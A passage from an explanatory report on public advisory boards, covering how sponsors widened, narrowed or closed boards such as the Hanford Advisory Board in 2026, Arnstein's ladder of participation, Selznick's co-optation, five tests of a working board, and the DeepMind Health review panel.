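Alarm preceded all three boards, but it explains the timing of the law or wider charter in only one case. Cambridge passed a law less than eight months after its first hearing, while people were still worried. The Three Mile Island panel got its wider charter seven years after the accident. The French commissions got their statute nearly thirty years after Fessenheim, in a year with no emergency. Alarm seems to lead to the creation of a board more reliably than it leads to later powers.

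Each sponsor also needed other people's consent, or at least their patience. The NRC faced years of cleanup beside a hostile public. France was building nuclear stations quickly and needed local politicians to accept them. In Cambridge the universities needed consent more than the sponsor did, because the council had already stopped some of their experiments and could do so again. This put the lay board in an unusually strong position, because if its members had failed to agree, Harvard would have faced a divided council with a moratorium in force.

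Elected officials supported all three boards and often sat on them. A county commissioner and then a mayor chaired the Three Mile Island panel. Politicians filled half the seats on the French commissions. Cambridge's board included two former councillors and reported, through the health commissioner, to a council that could pass its advice into law the same winter. The Prince William Sound council had comparable help from Congress after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

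In all three cases the sponsor did not run the hazardous site, which may matter as much as the other features they share. The NRC regulated the reactor's owner, the French départements did not operate power stations, and the city of Cambridge had no laboratory of its own, so a wider remit mostly meant more questions for someone else to answer. DOE, by contrast, sponsors the boards that advise on its own cleanup, so it would have to answer the extra questions itself. The Three Mile Island case fits this explanation quite well, because the NRC stopped widening the panel's remit at the point where the panel might have judged studies on which the NRC had relied.

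Three cases can't establish any of this firmly, especially since people remember them partly because the boards gained something. Other boards have had an alarm, a nervous sponsor and friendly politicians, and still lost members or money, or were abolished, when the sponsor's needs changed.

A place in law does seem to help a board last after public alarm fades. The Cambridge committee and the French commissions are both still at work, though most people have forgotten the original disputes. The Three Mile Island panel had only a charter that the NRC renewed every two years, and it ended in 1993. When TMI-2 Solutions, the company now dismantling the reactor, set up a new community panel, a long-standing residents' group refused to join because the company funded, managed and staffed it. TMI-Alert (2021) asked for an independent panel modeled on the old one, which the NRC had funded and staffed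 but whose reactor it had not owned.

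## When the sponsor narrows, replaces or closes the board

A sponsor that can widen a board's remit can usually also narrow it, replace the members, or let the charter expire. In 2026 the US Department of Energy (DOE) announced that it would replace the Hanford Advisory Board's members and cut the number of agencies the board advises, after 32 years of the old arrangement.

### Seats for tribes, unions and governments

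Hanford made nearly two-thirds of the plutonium for the US nuclear weapons programme. It still has 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 ageing underground tanks, as well as contaminated soil, groundwater and buildings. A binding agreement between DOE and two regulators, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and Washington State's Department of Ecology, sets standards and deadlines for the cleanup.

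The board replaced an earlier state board for Hanford in 1994. It slightly predates the charter that DOE uses for all eight of its cleanup boards. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972, although Cary wrote that the board predates that act too.

The Department of Energy, EPA and Washington State Department of Ecology's *Memorandum of Understanding*, apparently the version they signed in June 2008, reserved 28 of the board's seats for particular interests. Local governments had seven, Hanford's workforce five, and regional environmental and citizens' groups five. Three tribes whose treaty rights the cleanup affects, the Yakama, the Umatilla and the Nez Perce, had one each. The other eight went to local business, a local environmental interest, public health, universities and the state of Oregon, which lies downstream on the Columbia River. By 2025 the board also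 had ten seats for the public at large, for a total of 38, and alternates could bring it to about 70 people.

When a group's seat fell vacant, the group could nominate up to three people. The three agencies could interview the nominees and recommend one, but DOE made the appointment. The board's independence therefore depended on DOE's willingness to accept other people's nominees.

Under the memorandum, the two regulators also helped DOE draw up a yearly list of subjects on which advice would be useful, and helped plan the board's agendas. Board members could raise other subjects, which was more freedom than a strict reading of DOE's charter would allow.

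The members worked by consensus, so they sent a letter of advice only if a trade union, a county and an environmental group could all accept it. They sent 326 letters in 32 years, on subjects including budgets, cleanup priorities, missed deadlines, traffic safety and worker protection. As at Los Alamos, the number of letters is poor evidence of influence, but a letter that all these groups supported was harder to dismiss as one faction's opinion.

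The agencies did reply. NWPB's *Hanford Advisory Board Cools Heels Waiting For Energy Department* (2017) described the federal government as required to respond in writing, but the memorandum does not require this. In the most recent state reply, *Department of Ecology Response to Build and Maintain Community Support* (2026), the Washington State Department of Ecology accepted letter 326, on community support for treating the tank waste. Ecology sent the reply on 21 July, three weeks before DOE announced the changes.

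The meetings were also useful to people outside the board. Anna King, a radio reporter who has covered Hanford for nearly twenty years, told radio host Dave Miller that journalists often first heard of problems at the site when officials reported to the board, according to the transcript in Frost's *DOE overhauls the longtime Hanford Nuclear Reservation advisory board* (2026).

### Term limits and vacant seats

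DOE and some board members had argued about membership since at least 2012, when the department tried to introduce term limits. Some members saw this as an attempt to control the board, or even to remove people whose opinions DOE disliked. Steve Hudson, who began leading the board that year, acknowledged that it had a reputation for taking positions that DOE did not always welcome.

DOE kept pressing for term limits and broadly enforced them in 2022. The board lost members who knew the site well and had done much of the drafting in its subcommittees. The general arguments for term limits apply at Hanford too, and wanting turnover is not evidence that DOE wanted to silence the board. Even so, the limits were bound to first remove the members who had argued with DOE the longest.

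Slow appointments did more visible damage. The board did not meet from early June 2017 until at least October, because DOE's headquarters had not approved the terms of half the members. NWPB could not find out why. Some members worried that they were missing the chance to comment on the budget and on a plan to fill a tunnel with grout.

It happened again in 2025, when DOE did not approve the new members due to start that October. It had last approved new members on 1 October 2024. The membership list in Hanford Advisory Board (2025), published that same month, names a primary member for only 13 of the 28 group seats. Ten seats had neither a member nor an alternate, including those of Benton County, the Nez Perce Tribe and the cities of Richland, Kennewick and Pasco. The list has 32 people in total, including alternates and five members from the public. By contrast, the list in Hanford Advisory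 Board (2012) shows a member and at least one alternate for each of four regional groups, including Heart of America Northwest and the League of Women Voters.

Some of the gaps may have had other causes, such as a city that nominated nobody. But slides that the Department of Energy (2026) published for a meeting of its boards' leaders list the delay among the Hanford board's main concerns. People waiting for approval could join subcommittees and help with early drafts, but could not take part in final decisions on advice.

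The board still issued four letters in 2025, despite a long government shutdown. They concerned the safety of commuting workers, the contaminated 324 Building, public involvement, and ways to make the cleanup cheaper and faster.

At the same meeting, held near Hanford in spring 2026, the board's chair, Susan Coleman, warned that "we won't have a board" on 1 October, because every remaining member was waiting for approval. Kelly Snyder, the federal officer for all eight boards, acknowledged that the reviews were taking longer and said confirmations were coming (Beaver, 2026, *Hanford advisory group warns membership delays may jeopardize its work*).

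Susan Leckband, who helped lead the board for nearly two decades, believes DOE had been weakening it for years by not making appointments. She may be right about the effect, but DOE's motive is less certain. The Savannah River board was also waiting for confirmations, and the Oak Ridge board had just received four new members, so an overloaded headquarters could explain much of the delay.

### The announcement of August 2026

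Ray Geimer, DOE's manager at Hanford, told the members about the new structure at their meeting in Richland on 12 August 2026, though it was not on the agenda. *US Department of Energy whittles down Hanford board* (King, 2026) reports that Tom Sicilia, a member from Oregon's energy department, described a sombre silence in the room and called it unusual for this board.

From 1 October the board would have about 20 at-large members, each speaking only for themselves, and groups would no longer nominate anyone. Officials had sent 25 applications to the White House, which Cary reported would pick the members. Under the 2026 charter, the head of DOE's cleanup office still formally appoints them. But with only 25 applications for about 20 places, whoever chose which ones to send probably had more influence over the new board than whoever makes the final choice.

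The new board would advise only DOE. In a letter dated the same day, Geimer gave EPA and Ecology 60 days' notice that DOE was ending the memorandum, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE plans to shrink Hanford board; state blasts move*. He wrote that the three agencies had tried for several months to revise it but could not agree, and that DOE was open to negotiating a new one. The regulators therefore knew that DOE wanted changes, even if the board's members did not know this.

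Ecology could do little to keep the memorandum in force. Its terms describe it as legally unenforceable, and any of the three agencies could end it on 60 days' notice. Despite its standing in the region, the Hanford board had less legal protection than French commissions have had since 2006.

People who had answered the board's last call for volunteers may also have been surprised. That notice (Hanford Advisory Board, 2026), issued in January, listed press contacts at all three agencies and invited people to advise all three for terms beginning on 1 October.

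### DOE's reasons and the chair's support

Department of Energy officials said the change would modernise the board, give more weight to people who live near Hanford and open the board to more interested citizens. They also wanted the board to match the other seven cleanup boards and comply with the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), and they said its mission was unchanged.

The argument about local people has some merit. A Richland resident who belongs to no organisation could apply for only ten seats under the old structure and can now apply for twenty. But local governments, businesses, workers and other local interests already held about half of the 28 group seats, and DOE has not defined "local". The seats of the three largest nearby cities were vacant in October 2025. If any of those cities had a candidate waiting, DOE could have increased local representation just by approving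 that candidate.

It is harder to see why FACA required the change. DOE had treated Hanford's board as a FACA committee for years, and the memorandum made DOE responsible for meeting all the act's requirements. The act's rule on balance does not forbid members who represent an organisation. According to the Energy Communities Alliance, an association of local governments near DOE sites, DOE's expert board on cleanup was also under the act and could include people appointed to represent particular interests. DOE has a better argument about who receives the advice, because its charter names only DOE officials as recipients. But the charter archived in 2012 had the same limit, and the board advised three agencies under it.

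Matching the other boards would make the Hanford board easier to administer, and Coleman said those boards' model works well for them. But Hanford is DOE's largest cleanup. It affects two states and the treaty rights of three tribes, so the original reasons for giving it an unusual board still apply.

Coleman, who was in her last year on the board because of term limits, gave the most useful argument for change. She said the need for consensus had kept the board from advising on one of the biggest technical disputes at Hanford. DOE wants to turn more of the tank waste into grout, a concrete-like material, instead of glass. Ecology has accepted some grouting but opposes a key project. Because some members would not support grout, the board could not offer any advice on the subject. Coleman also said some people had declined a second term because they felt special interest groups dominated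 the board.

Her complaint about grout is serious. An agency facing a choice that will last for centuries gets no help from a board that stays silent, and the members who favoured grout had no way to say so collectively. But the voting rule caused this problem, and DOE could have changed it without taking away anyone's seat. For example, the board could have sent advice supported by three-quarters of its members and attached a statement from those who disagreed. DOE and the regulators would then have known how many groups opposed grout and why.

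### What the critics object to

Ecology's main objection was that DOE had acted alone. Ecology called the change the latest in several years of "decide-announce-defend" decisions, a phrase that groups at Hanford had also used with government auditors, and urged DOE to reconsider. Ryan Miller, an Ecology spokesperson, said the agency had valued hearing consensus advice directly from such a varied group. Ecology can still read what the new board publishes, and the chair can send it copies, but it no longer helps choose subjects, plan agendas or recommend members.

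That loss probably matters more than the reduction in seats. As at Prince William Sound, the regulators can enforce some of what citizens can only request, so advice addressed to the regulators had a second way to take effect.

The tribes' objection is about their status as sovereign nations. Members from the Yakama, Umatilla and Nez Perce spoke on the board for their governments. Under the new structure, a tribal citizen may apply for an at-large seat but speaks only as an individual, and a tribe may send a nonvoting liaison. Rose Ferri, who represented the Yakama Nation as an alternate, said she was "stunned". Gerry Pollet, a state legislator and the director of the watchdog group Heart of America Northwest, called the plan highly disrespectful of sovereign nations. DOE has promised to keep working closely with its tribal partners, and the tribes can still deal with DOE outside the board.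 But a tribe that negotiates with DOE in private can't persuade a county or a union the way it could at a board meeting.

Watchdog groups had the most to lose. Nikolas Peterson, director of Hanford Challenge, which campaigns for workers' safety, said DOE had "wiped out the voices that hold them accountable" and called the change a power grab. The board's vice chair, Miya Burke, held Hanford Challenge's seat, so the board's two leaders came from opposite sides of this argument.

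Peterson infers DOE's motive from who lost a seat. The known facts are the reasons DOE gave, the failed talks with the regulators, and the decision to tell the members only after the matter was settled. These facts show that DOE did not want advice from the board about the board's own future, but they don't show that it was punishing the members for earlier advice. Some of that advice, such as the letter about cutting costs, was hardly hostile.

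Leckband doubted that anyone on the new board would ask hard questions, or that DOE would answer them. This may be too pessimistic, since the at-large members at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos have asked many awkward questions. But those members have no organisation behind them to pay a lawyer, keep old files or nominate a successor who will keep asking such questions.

Pollet also argued that the change could backfire on DOE, because courts or elected leaders would be more likely to block its decisions if the board represented fewer viewpoints. This is plausible, since a board on which every likely opponent has a seat can warn an agency about trouble before the agency spends any money.

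### After 1 October

By late November 2026, DOE had still not announced any appointments to the new board on its news page, *Learn more about Advisory & Citizen Boards*, though it had announced a virtual meeting for the leaders of all the cleanup boards on 10 November. DOE may have appointed people at Hanford without announcing it on the page, but if so, their names were not widely known.

Pollet had called on Washington State to set up its own board and make DOE pay for it. In August the state had not decided whether to protest, and by late November there was no public sign that it had created such a board. DOE could not dissolve a state board, which would be a large advantage, but it could refuse to pay for the board or stop sending officials to its meetings.

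Oregon shows how this can work, because it already has a board. The Oregon Department of Energy's *Oregon Hanford Cleanup Board Meeting Notice and Agenda (Day 1)* (2026) lists updates from DOE, Ecology and EPA on the afternoon of 2 November, a talk on grouting by a national laboratory scientist, the introduction of a new member from the Umatilla tribes, and public comment. One of DOE's items was public engagement for Oregonians, who had just lost their two reserved seats at Hanford. The three agencies could therefore still meet an outside board together in Oregon after DOE had ended the agreement under which they did so in Washington.

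### DOE's expert board

DOE drew much less public attention when it ended its Environmental Management Advisory Board. Created in 1992, this expert board advised the head of the cleanup office on management and large projects. The Secretary of Energy appointed its members for two-year terms, and it met in public twice a year. One of its last reports, in July 2024, covered good practice in treating and monitoring contaminated groundwater.

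The board's charter expired on 12 January 2026. An email told members that officials had decided "to sunset the board". When Exchange Monitor asked DOE why, a spokesperson praised the members but gave no reason. DOE did not have to explain further, because under FACA the board could lapse without a decision to abolish it.

The motive is therefore unknown, and even the critics alleged little. The Energy Communities Alliance said it was disappointed, and pointed out that several members came from the states, tribes and local governments that host DOE's sites, and that some of the cleanup office's leaders had once sat on the board. The board was friendly, and DOE claimed to have adopted almost all of its advice, so a dislike of criticism doesn't explain the closure very well. Saving money or a general wish for fewer committees might, but DOE has given neither as its reason.

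### New Mexico's Environmental Evaluation Group

The Environmental Evaluation Group was a small team of paid scientists and engineers, more like the staff that community boards lack than like a board. New Mexico set it up in 1978, with DOE funding, to check the department's plans for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in the south-east of the state. A law Congress passed in 1988 moved the group to a state university, the New Mexico Institute of Mining and Technology. The group reviewed DOE's safety analyses and took its own samples of air, water and soil. In 2004 it lost its federal funding and closed.

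The closure itself doesn't show why DOE stopped funding the group. The department may have tired of paying for criticism, but the group had questioned its technical work for a quarter of a century, and DOE had kept funding it in earlier years, so the criticism doesn't explain the timing. Officials could also argue that the main job was over, because the repository had opened in 1999 and both EPA and the state regulated it. However, a repository needs watching for as long as it accepts waste.

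The group had what most boards want, including its own experts, a base outside DOE and recognition in federal law. But it still depended for its money on DOE, the department it reviewed. The French commissions have a milder form of the same weakness.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board examined major computer break-ins, much as accident investigators examine plane crashes. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran it, with members from government and private companies. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, but in 2024 it published a severe report on Microsoft, concluding that the company could have prevented hackers linked to China from breaking into government email accounts.

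In January 2025 the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. On the first day of President Trump's second term, the acting head of DHS ended the membership of every advisory committee in the department, which left the board with no members to finish the investigation. He said this was to avoid misuse of resources and to concentrate on national security.

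Critics complained that the dismissals helped the hackers, and some Democrats in Congress suspected that the administration wanted to fill the board with loyalists. The order covered all of the department's committees, including many with no connection to hacking, so stopping this inquiry was probably not its main purpose. But the inquiry was well known and officials could easily have made an exception for it, so at best they didn't think it was worth one.

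### Seven cases compared

The table sets these four cases beside the three in which a board gained a wider remit or a place in law.

| Board | Pressure | Sponsor's response | Legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island panel | Residents' fears about their health | Added health to the charter in 1986, with limits | Nuclear Regulatory Commission charter, renewed every two years | Wider remit, then closed in 1993 |
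| French nuclear commissions | Local opposition to plants, later distrust after Chernobyl | Encouraged commissions in 1981 and required them in 2006 | Circular, then national law | Stronger rights, still at work |
| Cambridge review board | Fear of recombinant DNA research | City council turned its advice into law | Council vote, then city ordinance | Permanent committee, still at work |
| Hanford Advisory Board | Advice DOE did not always welcome, disputes over membership | Announced fewer members, federal selection and advice to DOE alone | DOE's shared charter and an unenforceable memorandum | Group seats and the link to regulators ended |
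| Environmental Management Advisory Board | None obvious | Let the charter expire | DOE charter, renewed every two years | Closed in 2026 |
| Environmental Evaluation Group | Long record of questioning DOE's work | Federal funding ended | Federal law and a DOE contract | Closed in 2004 |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Critical report on Microsoft, inquiry under way | Dismissed members of all the department's committees | Presidential order | Inquiry stopped in 2025 |

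The table includes only boards that were changed or closed, so it can't establish that public alarm strengthens boards or that criticism from their own members gets them closed, even though the cases seem to suggest both. A board that argued with its sponsor for twenty years and kept the same charter would not be in the table.

Studying only the boards that gained powers, or only those that closed, can be misleading. Suppose 80 of 100 boards come under pressure, and in both the pressured and unpressured groups, one board in ten gains powers and one in ten closes. Pressure then makes no difference to either outcome. But anyone who studied only the ten boards that gained powers would find that eight had been under pressure, and anyone who studied only the ten that closed would find the same. Each could write a convincing history that wrongly identified pressure as the cause.

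The cases are also not independent. The same administration made three of the four cuts within twenty months, and it may have been cutting committees for reasons unrelated to any one board's behaviour. DOE sponsored or funded the board in three of the four cuts. The seven rows therefore contain much less information than seven boards picked at random would.

"Pressure" also covers different things here. At Three Mile Island it came from frightened neighbours, and at Hanford it came partly from board members who would not agree to what DOE wanted. Most of the public protest over the Hanford board followed the announcement in August, so it can't have caused the decision.

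The cases show more about how a sponsor can weaken a board than about why it does so. DOE ended the Hanford memorandum with a letter and its expert board simply by letting a date pass. A fairer test of motive would start with all thirteen of DOE's cleanup boards, including the five that have closed, and record how much each one disagreed with DOE in a given year before checking what happened to it the next year. This test would include the boards that rarely disagreed, though thirteen boards under one sponsor might still be too few to settle the question.

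## How to tell a working board from a fig leaf

Outsiders can rarely prove why a sponsor created or closed a board, so they do better to look at what the board can do. One well-known test is how much power its members have. Another is who is using whom when an organisation brings its possible opponents inside.

### Eight rungs

*A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight kinds of participation. Most of its examples come from Model Cities, a federal programme that paid American cities to plan the renewal of poor neighbourhoods. Arnstein had been the programme's chief adviser on participation. In her view, participation meant a redistribution of power, and inviting people to meetings without giving up any power was an empty ritual.

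| Rung | What happens | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Residents run the programme | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | Residents hold most of the seats, or a veto | Citizen power |
| 6. Partnership | Residents and officials share the planning and negotiate their differences | Citizen power |
| 5. Placation | Residents advise and officials decide | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions through surveys and hearings | Tokenism |
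| 3. Informing | Officials tell residents about a plan, often late | Tokenism |
| 2. Therapy | Officials try to correct residents' attitudes | Nonparticipation |
| 1. Manipulation | Officials use residents' names to show support | Nonparticipation |

"A Ladder of Citizen Participation" places advisory boards on two of its eight rungs. The bottom rung includes committees whose members lent their names to urban renewal plans and spent their meetings listening to officials. Better boards reach the fifth rung, where members can advise for as long as they like but officials decide whether the advice is legitimate or feasible.

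Arnstein called the three middle rungs tokenism because people on them can speak but can't make anyone act on what they say. They also may not know what they could ask for. In surveys, poor mothers often put play areas for small children first because they assumed a small request had the best chance. Arnstein thought they might have ranked play areas lower if they had known free health insurance was an option.

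A board whose sponsor may reject its advice can't rise above the fifth rung of Arnstein's ladder. The ladder therefore doesn't separate the Prince William Sound council, which has a funding contract and a place in federal law, from a board of volunteers who depend on briefings from the US Department of Energy (DOE). But Arnstein named two things that make a difference on that rung: the quality of the members' technical help and how well their community has organised to press its demands. She also conceded that a realistic ladder might have 150 rungs.

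### Co-optation in both directions

The sociologist Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in his 1949 book *TVA and the Grass Roots*. Congress had created the TVA in 1933 to build dams, generate power and develop a poor farming region, and its leaders took pride in working through local institutions. Selznick called it co-optation when an organisation brings outsiders into its leadership or policy-making to protect its own stability or existence.

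He described two forms. In formal co-optation, the organisation publicly appoints outsiders or sets up a body for them, usually because it needs legitimacy or help running a programme. The outsiders take on some of the responsibility for its decisions but gain little power over them. The TVA's local farmers' associations, which helped run its fertiliser trials, were an example. A cleanup board that only passes on official information would be another.

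In informal co-optation, an organisation gives real power to groups that could do it serious damage, and keeps quiet about it because an open admission would weaken its claim to be in charge. The TVA ran its farm programme through state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the main lobby for better-off farmers. Their support helped the agency survive, but they also came to shape its policy. The TVA's farm staff sided against other federal agencies, including one that helped poor farmers, and pressed the TVA to keep less of the land around its reservoirs in public ownership.

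The Tennessee Valley Authority was changed by the land-grant colleges it had absorbed. *Missing in Action* (2015), an assessment of Selznick's later influence, describes his concern with how interest groups deflect an organisation from its goals. *New Organizational Leadership* applies the idea to states and international bodies that bring in charities and private standard setters, and warns that doing so can shift leadership from one organisation to another.

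This is only mildly encouraging for a community board. The colleges could change the TVA because it needed them, and DOE doesn't need the volunteers at Oak Ridge in the same way. The colleges' influence also hurt poorer farmers. Anyone judging a board should also find out who else influences the sponsor, since a large contractor may be able to do so far more easily than the board can.

Sponsors can still have selfish reasons to let a board influence their decisions. Holdo, in *Power Games*, argues that even if people in power always act to keep it, co-opting their critics may often be the wrong strategy, because it doesn't produce the legitimacy that genuine cooperation does. A sponsor that needs its neighbours to believe it may therefore have to give them a real say. Holdo's argument is about what would be rational, and many sponsors may misjudge their own interests.

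### What a board can do without power

A board that never wins a vote can still make an operator explain itself in public. An official who has to defend a decision at an open meeting needs a reason for it, and once the reason is in the minutes, other people can check it. At Oak Ridge, for example, a regulator, a reporter or next year's board can now ask DOE for the groundwater data that its official did not yet have in March 2026. Some officials will drop a weak plan before the meeting because they don't want to defend it. That might be the most useful thing a board does, although nobody would count it as an accepted recommendation.

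One of Arnstein's own cases supports this defence. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents needed lessons in how to shop, because local storekeepers overcharged them. The residents replied that the same storekeepers gave credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners and residents agreed to replace the lessons with new places to get credit. This was consultation, one rung below an advisory board, and it changed the programme because the residents knew something the planners didn't.

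Public explanation works less well when members can't judge what they hear. At a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, black residents asked why the city planned four play areas for the white part of a neighbourhood and two for the black part, when the population was evenly split. An official gave a long, technical answer about land and costs per square foot. Most of the residents plainly didn't follow it, and they endorsed the plan. Federal observers in the room could see fairer options within the budget. An engineer or planner working for the residents might have pointed these out on the spot.

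More power doesn't always make a board better, either. Arnstein wrote mostly about housing, schools and services, where neighbourhood residents lived with the results. The effects of a decision at a hazardous site can reach much further. If Oak Ridge's residents controlled its waste, they might reasonably vote to send all of it to another state, whose residents would have no vote. Control would also make board members responsible for the outcome, and people who had designed a landfill would be poor critics of it if it leaked.

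She acknowledged the objections that control could fragment public services, cost more, clash with professional standards, let opportunists take over, or leave residents in charge without enough money to succeed. She answered that the people demanding control believed every other way of ending their victimisation had failed. That answer is strong for a neglected city district but weaker for the neighbours of a nuclear site, who can also turn to a state regulator or a court.

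An advisory board could still adopt one feature of the partnership rung, where neither side can change the ground rules alone. The Hanford board lacked this protection. Officials could give up the power to rewrite the board's rules at will and still keep the final say over the cleanup.

### Five tests

The dispute over power leaves room for practical tests. An outsider can apply the following five with public documents and a few telephone calls.

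One sign of a working board is that it can choose its own topics. A reader can check this by counting the recommendations from a two-year period that no official asked for. A written right to raise any subject is worth less if officials approve every agenda. A board that has never raised an unwelcome subject may have had an unusually open sponsor, or its members may have learned not to try.

The sponsor should have to answer the board in writing, with reasons, by a set date. Without a deadline, an official can always say that the reply is on its way. The requirement should be in a rule that the sponsor can't easily change. DOE's 90-day target is useful, but DOE set it and can drop it.

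One test is whether the board learns of incidents before the press does. A reviewer can check this by comparing, for a few incidents, the date of the incident, the date members heard of it and the date of the first news story. This is probably the hardest of the five tests to fake. Reporters at Hanford often first heard of problems when officials told the board, so the Hanford board sometimes passed even though its charter didn't require early notice. But early notice can harm members if they have to keep it secret, because neighbours who find out later will blame them along with the operator.

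If a sponsor has clearly reversed an announced decision on the board's advice, that is good evidence that the board works. The announcement shows what the sponsor intended to do, and claims of influence usually lack that evidence. The absence of a reversal is much weaker evidence that the board is a fig leaf, because a sponsor that listens early will seldom have to reverse itself. A cynical sponsor could also announce something it never wanted and then drop it, so it helps to check whether the sponsor lost anything by the change.

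One way to judge a board is to ask who can dismiss its members or abolish it, either openly or by quieter methods such as not renewing terms, leaving seats empty or cutting funding.

The table applies the tests to the charter that the U.S. Department of Energy filed in March 2026 and to the French commissions. The French entries draw on *Ma Cli*, a guide for commission members from ANCCLI, the commissions' national federation.

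| Test | US cleanup charter, 2026 | French commissions under the 2006 law |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses its own topics | Doubtful. Advice on particular activities comes at officials' request | Largely yes, on nuclear safety and its effects. Members can question the operator, suggest subjects and ask for independent studies |
| Written answer by a date | No. The 90-day target is in a separate DOE policy | The guide mentions no deadline |
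| Hears of incidents before the press | The charter does not mention incidents | Partly. The operator and the authorities brief members on incidents, but the guide does not say how soon |
| An announced decision has changed | A charter can't show this. DOE's reply to Recommendation 260 promised only to evaluate a pipe | A law can't show this. Each commission's record would have to |
| Who can dismiss it | The head of the cleanup office can remove members, and the board ends after two years unless DOE renews it | A commission is compulsory, so ending the system would take a new law. The head of the département council appoints the members, and the guide gives no rule on removing them |

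The French commissions do better on paper, mainly because a missed renewal date can't make one lapse. They are less safe from local politics. The person who appoints the members leads a council that may depend on the plant for jobs and tax, and elected politicians must fill at least 40 percent of the seats, according to ANCCLI, down from half in the 2008 decree. The guide also sets out what members may do, but not what the 34 commissions actually do in a year.

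The five tests don't cover public access, where the American boards do better. US law generally requires their meetings to be open to the public, while the French guide provides for at least one public meeting a year. A French commission could therefore pass all five tests while the people living beside the plant see almost nothing of its work.

Adding up the passes into a score would be a mistake. The test on dismissal affects all the others, because a sponsor that can replace members can punish them for choosing an awkward topic or publicising a late reply. But a board that hears about incidents promptly and can tell the neighbours is worth having even if it has never changed a decision.

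When the charter comes up for renewal in March 2028, DOE could improve its results with three small changes, none of which would give the members a veto. It could let each local board add one subject a year to the work plan without approval, put the 90-day deadline in the charter, and tell the boards about incidents when it tells the regulators.

### Staying or resigning

A member who concludes that a board is failing these tests must decide whether to stay. Members who stay keep their access to briefings and officials, and they can record a dissent in the minutes or repeat a question at the next meeting. If a member resigns, the sponsor may appoint someone more agreeable or leave the seat empty. The most critical members are also likely to leave first, so the sponsor faces less criticism from those who remain.

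One reason to leave is that a respected doctor or well-known campaigner helps the sponsor by making the board look independent, whether or not anyone takes their advice. Staying can also keep complaints inside the meeting room when they might do more good outside it. The panel at Three Mile Island ran this risk too, because it gave residents a regular place to take their anger. But a member can use a resignation only once, and it works only if people notice. A single volunteer on a DOE board would struggle to make the news by leaving. Several prominent members who leave together have a better chance, as happened at Axon, the maker of Tasers, in 2022.

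Threatening to withhold support can achieve more than either choice. Philadelphia officials wrote an application of more than 400 pages for Model Cities money, then asked community leaders to endorse it at a hastily called meeting. The leaders refused, and one threatened a neighbourhood protest against the application unless they had a couple of weeks to review it. The officials agreed, and the residents used the time to replace their weak advisory role with a share of the power. The city sent in their version word for word. The residents' organisation was to get five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, and it obtained more than $20,000 a month for its work, including its own planners.

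This was fairly typical of the cities where residents gained power. Arnstein counted about fifteen of the 75 first-round cities that had come to share power with residents to a significant degree. Angry residents had forced the change in all but one of them, Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city hall itself offered to share power.

Philadelphia's residents had leverage because the city wanted their endorsement before it applied for the money. Holdo similarly argues that critics can bargain with their cooperation as long as the other side needs the legitimacy it brings. The best time to set conditions is therefore before joining, or before the sponsor wants to announce that the board supports something. DOE can clean up a site without its board's approval, so board members have less to bargain with. They can still say publicly what would make them leave, such as a second recommendation going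 unanswered for a year, or the sponsor claiming in a press release that they support a plan they never reviewed. This gives the sponsor fair warning and makes it harder for members to keep making excuses for it.

Research on what members report gives only indirect help. Some people interviewed at DOE's sites in 2002 valued their boards despite their doubts about headquarters. A 1968 federal staff study of the Model Cities programme found that some residents went to as many as three to five meetings a week without knowing their basic rights under the programme, such as the right to refuse technical help from city staff they distrusted. Members can be busy on a board that has little effect, so their own sense of being useful is a poor guide to whether to stay. Neither study set out to compare members who resigned with members who stayed.

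Some people also leave for reasons that have little to do with the sponsor, like the Hanford members who turned down a second term because of other members' influence. A sponsor could easily confuse such departures with protests, so a member who resigns over the sponsor's conduct should publish the reason.

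## Advisory boards at technology companies

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) does not apply to a company's own advisory board, so the company can appoint whomever it likes, hold every meeting in private and publish no minutes. It can usually also rewrite the board's charter, if there is one, without telling anyone.

Members of company advisory boards often have to sign confidentiality agreements, so an adviser who hears something alarming about an unreleased product may have to keep quiet. A volunteer adviser at Oak Ridge, by contrast, can repeat anything an official says at an open meeting.

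Companies can also offer advisory boards three things that the US Department of Energy (DOE) doesn't give its cleanup boards: pay for members, a look at a product while it is still easy to change, and action on advice within weeks. Companies depend on staff, customers and shareholders, who may care whether the company listens to its board. Several technology companies have set up such boards since 2016, on very different terms.

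### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

DeepMind, a British AI company that Google bought in 2014, launched a health division in February 2016. It was already working with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, on Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses to signs of acute kidney injury. Many people were uneasy about a Google company handling hospital records, so DeepMind appointed nine outside reviewers at the launch.

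The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel had generous terms. According to its first annual report (2017), members signed no confidentiality agreement and could speak to the press whenever they wished. They elected their own chair, the former member of parliament Julian Huppert, and chose which subjects to review. DeepMind required only that they publish a report every year. It gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, whom they could hire without its approval. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind agreed to increase the budget.

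DeepMind kept control of the membership, and Mustafa Suleyman, one of its founders, personally appointed all nine reviewers. He had not worked with any of them before, and he wrote that he wanted people who would "yell at us". The reviewers called this method ad hoc and asked for a better one.

The panel spent some of the money on a security firm, which examined everything from the app's code to the physical protection of the data centre. The panel published the firm's full report, including a handful of minor failings. In *A New model for oversight of technology companies*, Huppert recalls asking Microsoft's health business whether it would consider doing the same. It replied that it didn't need to because it knew its product was secure.

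The panel also hired a lawyer, who concluded that DeepMind had not broken the law in its handling of Royal Free patients' records. In July 2017, a day before the panel's report came out, the UK's Information Commissioner ruled that the Royal Free had broken data protection law by giving DeepMind patient details to test the app. She agreed with the panel's lawyer that DeepMind had only processed the data on the hospital's behalf. Huppert says the panel would have published the legal opinion whatever it concluded, and there is no reason to doubt him. But because the opinion was favourable, nobody found out how DeepMind would have treated the panel after a damaging one.

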